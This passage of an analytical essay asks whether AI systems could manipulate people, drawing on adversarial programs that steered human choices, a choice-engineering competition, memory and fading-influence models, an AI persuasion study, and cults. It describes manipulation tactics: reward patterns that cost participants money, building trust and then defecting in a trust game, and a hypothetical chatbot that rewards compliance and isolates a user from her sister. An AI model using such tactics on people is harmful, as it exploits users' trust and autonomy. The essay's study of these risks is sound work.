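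This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd. Even without the password, the sender can make the outcome almost perfectly predictable, because the receiver will almost certainly get zeros. The password lets the sender choose among outcomes, which their formula doesn't measure. The limit on inputs also holds, because the sender still has to supply all million bits of the message.

Another participant doubted that this applies to much outside computers. If the world in general worked like a lock, they argued, we would have magic, and a tiny formula or gesture would produce massive results. The questioner replied that knowing which catalyst to use to make ammonia in the Haber process lets people produce a great deal of food and explosives. The doubter answered that this is knowledge of nature's laws, which apply everywhere, while a password is knowledge of one particular thing. A later post argued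 that a little knowledge produces a lot of optimisation only where the world is already set up for it. For example, someone who steals a rich player's password in an online game relies on the wealth the player has built up, and also has to know how the game works.

People have something like passwords too. A fraudster might learn that Ana's sister is travelling alone in Peru. With only those few bits of information, a message about a stolen passport could succeed where a thousand general appeals would have failed. As with the game account, he relies on something already there, Ana's willingness to help her sister, so he can get only the kind of help she would give a stranded sister.

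A manipulator can also get feedback from someone other than the target. In the "Trojan Sky" thread, one commenter assumed that the attackers couldn't observe the effects of their broadcasts and so couldn't tell why an attack had failed. Ngo replied that the AIs could create humans to experiment on. Researchers have done something similar by training a computer model to imitate people's choices and practising on the model.

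### A hundred choices between two squares

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained computer programs called adversaries to steer people in three simple tasks. Training on real people would have taken too long, so they first trained a small neural network to predict what people would do. The adversaries then learned by playing against this network.

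In one task, people chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, a smiling or sad face showed whether they had won a cent. The adversary aimed to make them choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It decided before each choice which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it couldn't reward the target every time.

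The 157 participants chose the target 70 per cent of the time. The adversary used the simulated person to track their choices and continually estimate what they would do next. It tended to put rewards on the target when they were likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when they were unlikely to notice.

If we treat each choice separately, and the target is equally likely to be on the left or right, a 70 per cent success rate gives an onlooker about 0.12 bits of information about the target per choice. That is roughly 100 times as much as the least-altered omelette pictures gave. But the adversary had only two possible targets, so watching all 100 choices could reveal at most one bit about which one it had.

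The adversary's success also depended on having a good model of people. It scored 76.4 per cent against the simulated person, while an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm scored 58.1 per cent. An adversary that worked well on people scored only 55.2 per cent against the algorithm.

In another task, people saw 350 shapes in sequence and had to press the space bar for a common shape but not for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it worked in an open loop, meaning it received no information about how each person was doing. The 139 participants who faced it made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

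The remaining task was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary chose whether to return none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the tripled amount. One adversary's objective was to maximize its own earnings. It returned a lot at first, which encouraged people to invest, then sharply cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a player that chose repayments at random. Another adversary's objective was to equalize earnings, and it narrowed the earnings gap between the players.

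The trust game is the clearest example here of early inputs making later ones more effective. With five options in each of ten rounds, the adversary had 5^10, or nearly 10 million, possible series of repayments, but it used them to influence a single quantity, the amount that people invested.

### The choice-engineering competition

Dezfouli and colleagues took the two-square task from Dan and Loewenstein (2019). That paper, *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a competition to find the best way of steering people's choices. Entrants designed rules for handing out the 50 rewards. Some rules fixed the order in advance, and others reacted to what each participant did. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

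In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report that two versions of a reactive program they designed did best. Across both versions, people chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. The program rewarded the target in a regular pattern, with slowly lengthening gaps, for as long as the participant stuck with it. If the participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped and began again only when they returned. The program hid most of the other option's rewards in rounds when the participant seemed committed to the target.

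The participants lost money by following the pattern. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won about 28 rewards, while the rest won 24.6 on average.

The organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that mathematical models of choice could steer people better than general psychological principles. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues drew a different lesson, since they had started from the general principle that people like patterns.

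Comparing the programs that reacted to each person's behavior with those that didn't is more useful for the counting objection. The winning program beat the best fixed order by only about five percentage points. In this task, most of the influence came from knowing how people usually behave, and watching a particular person added much less. Feedback might help more when people differ more or have more than two options.

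### Two bits per second

A manipulator can build on Monday's message on Friday only if the target retains something from it. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people store about 2 bits per second in long-term memory. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in 500 million times as much. The eye sends out about 5 million times as much under natural conditions, and even the 10 bits per second that a person can deliberately use is five times as much.

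At Landauer's rate, five minutes under Ngo's sky would leave about 600 bits in memory, out of the 2.4 billion that the commenter's figure implies. If Ana stored 2 bits in every waking second for 80 years and forgot none, she would have about 3.4 billion bits, the size of 11 minutes of high-definition video.

This gives the sceptic a much better argument against lasting control than against momentary control. A film may contain enough bits to specify years of behaviour, but Ana can't remember most of them. If a manipulator wanted her to remember a separate 10-bit response for each of 1,000 situations, she would have to memorise 10,000 bits, which would take about 83 minutes. Ten million situations would take more than two years of her waking time.

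A goal is much easier to store. Picking out one goal in a million takes about 20 bits, which a person would store in ten seconds at this rate. But the estimate covers only what people learn, so it may miss other lasting effects, such as a change in mood.

### When influence fades

A simple model shows how fading limits repetition. Suppose each contact adds an amount e to the manipulator's influence, and a fraction d of his total influence fades before the next contact. His influence x just after a contact stops growing when the new contact only replaces what has faded:

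x = (1 − d)x + e, so x = e/d

For example, suppose each message raises the chance that Ana gives money to a cause by five percentage points, and a fifth of the total increase fades before the next message. The increase is 5 points after the first message, 9 after the second and 12.2 after the third. It approaches 25 points but never exceeds that, because at 25 the fifth that fades equals the five points the next message adds. If a fraction d of the increase fades between messages, repetition can multiply the effect of one message by at most 1/d, which is five in this case.

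The model assumes that every message works equally well, but later messages might work better if Ana comes to trust the sender. If each contact also adds a fraction k of the influence the sender had after the last one, his influence levels off at e/(d − k). With k at 10 per cent, that level is 50 points instead of 25. With k at 20 per cent, trust grows as fast as influence fades, and the model has no upper limit, though a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. Whether a manipulator can keep building on earlier success therefore depends on both rates, which we need experiments to measure.

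### Ten months after a conversation

The best recent evidence on fading is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

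The debaters raised agreement by about 8 points compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the human persuaders reliably beat the AI average, even after 43 of the debaters had studied and practised against the AI that had beaten them.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true.

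A persuader benefits from sending more words, but not in proportion. With more than five times as many words per message, the AI had only about 40 per cent more effect. The researchers compared conversations only with other conversations, so we can't tell how much the AI gained by responding to what people said.

A fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7. Actions are better evidence than opinions here because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, earlier research found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated.

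In September 2026, the researchers contacted everybody again. Among the 2,782 people who rated their policy again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after it, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

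About a seventh of the AI's effect on opinions therefore lasted. That is more than one might expect from a single 14-minute chat, but a poor basis for controlling somebody. To see what regular conversations might do, we can put these figures into the model and assume that influence fades at a steady rate. For the third column below, we assume that every conversation adds 12.9 points. For the last column, we assume that Ana starts 50 points short of complete agreement and that each conversation closes about a quarter of the remaining gap.

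| Time between conversations | Share of influence that fades | Level if every conversation adds 12.9 points | Level if the gains shrink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten months | 85% | 15 | 14 |
| One month | 17% | 74 | 33 |
| One week | 4% | 299, which is impossible | 44 |

Conversations ten months apart achieve hardly more than a single conversation. Weekly conversations could bring Ana close to complete agreement, even if each one moves her less than the last. The gains would have to shrink somehow, because constant gains lead to the impossible figure.

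These are calculations rather than experimental findings. Influence may fade fastest in the first few weeks, and Ana may get bored of the same arguments. Many participants had several conversations, but within each experiment they discussed a different policy every time. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. They also note that long text conversations are hard to arrange without paying participants.

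Even the largest influence in the table is on a single opinion. Someone who wanted to be able to give Ana any of a million goals would need to find conversations that worked for each one, and some goals would be much harder to persuade her to adopt than a policy proposal.

### Cults and ordinary power

Cults are the obvious example of gaining great influence over people by repetition. The sceptic in the "Trojan Sky" thread rejected the comparison between cults and a single image, and instead likened a cult's methods to a screen that promises you things for doing what it wants, raises the stakes, and builds up a record of keeping its word. In the sceptic's view, such a screen would be worrying, but it would be "not really distinct from generic powerseeking problems" rather than an adversarial input.

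The sceptic also argued that hypnosis wears off because the brain tends to return to its usual state, and that a mechanism that kept itself going indefinitely would have to be very precise. A cult doesn't need such a mechanism, because it can renew its influence every day. It may also make that influence fade more slowly by keeping members away from people who disagree.

This is a convincing answer to Ngo's story. Cults don't show that a few minutes of patterns in the sky could give anyone a lasting new purpose. Grayson Chao added that cult members still act like people with unusual priorities, not like zombies.

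It is less convincing as reassurance. If Ana gives her house to a group that has spent two years winning her over, she has lost it just as surely as if a picture had made her give it away. The adversary in the trust game also built up a good record and then exploited it, in only ten rounds.

The sceptic could reply that the counting objection covers only systems that influence people through what they see and hear. Many of a cult's methods are outside its scope, such as feeding and housing members or threatening to throw them out. But praise, attention, company and shame can all reach Ana through a screen. A chatbot that was warm when she did as it asked and cold when she didn't would reward and punish her through inputs alone. To that extent, calling the method ordinary power does not remove the danger.

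The distinction still matters for how Ana could protect herself. An image that worked in seconds would leave no time for anyone to intervene. Ordinary influence takes longer and depends on her coming back. A daily 14-minute conversation occupies about 1.5 per cent of her waking hours, while a cult she lives with can fill nearly all of them. An app can't lock her in, so it would have to persuade her to stop answering her sister's calls. Until it did, her sister could keep telling her to delete the app.
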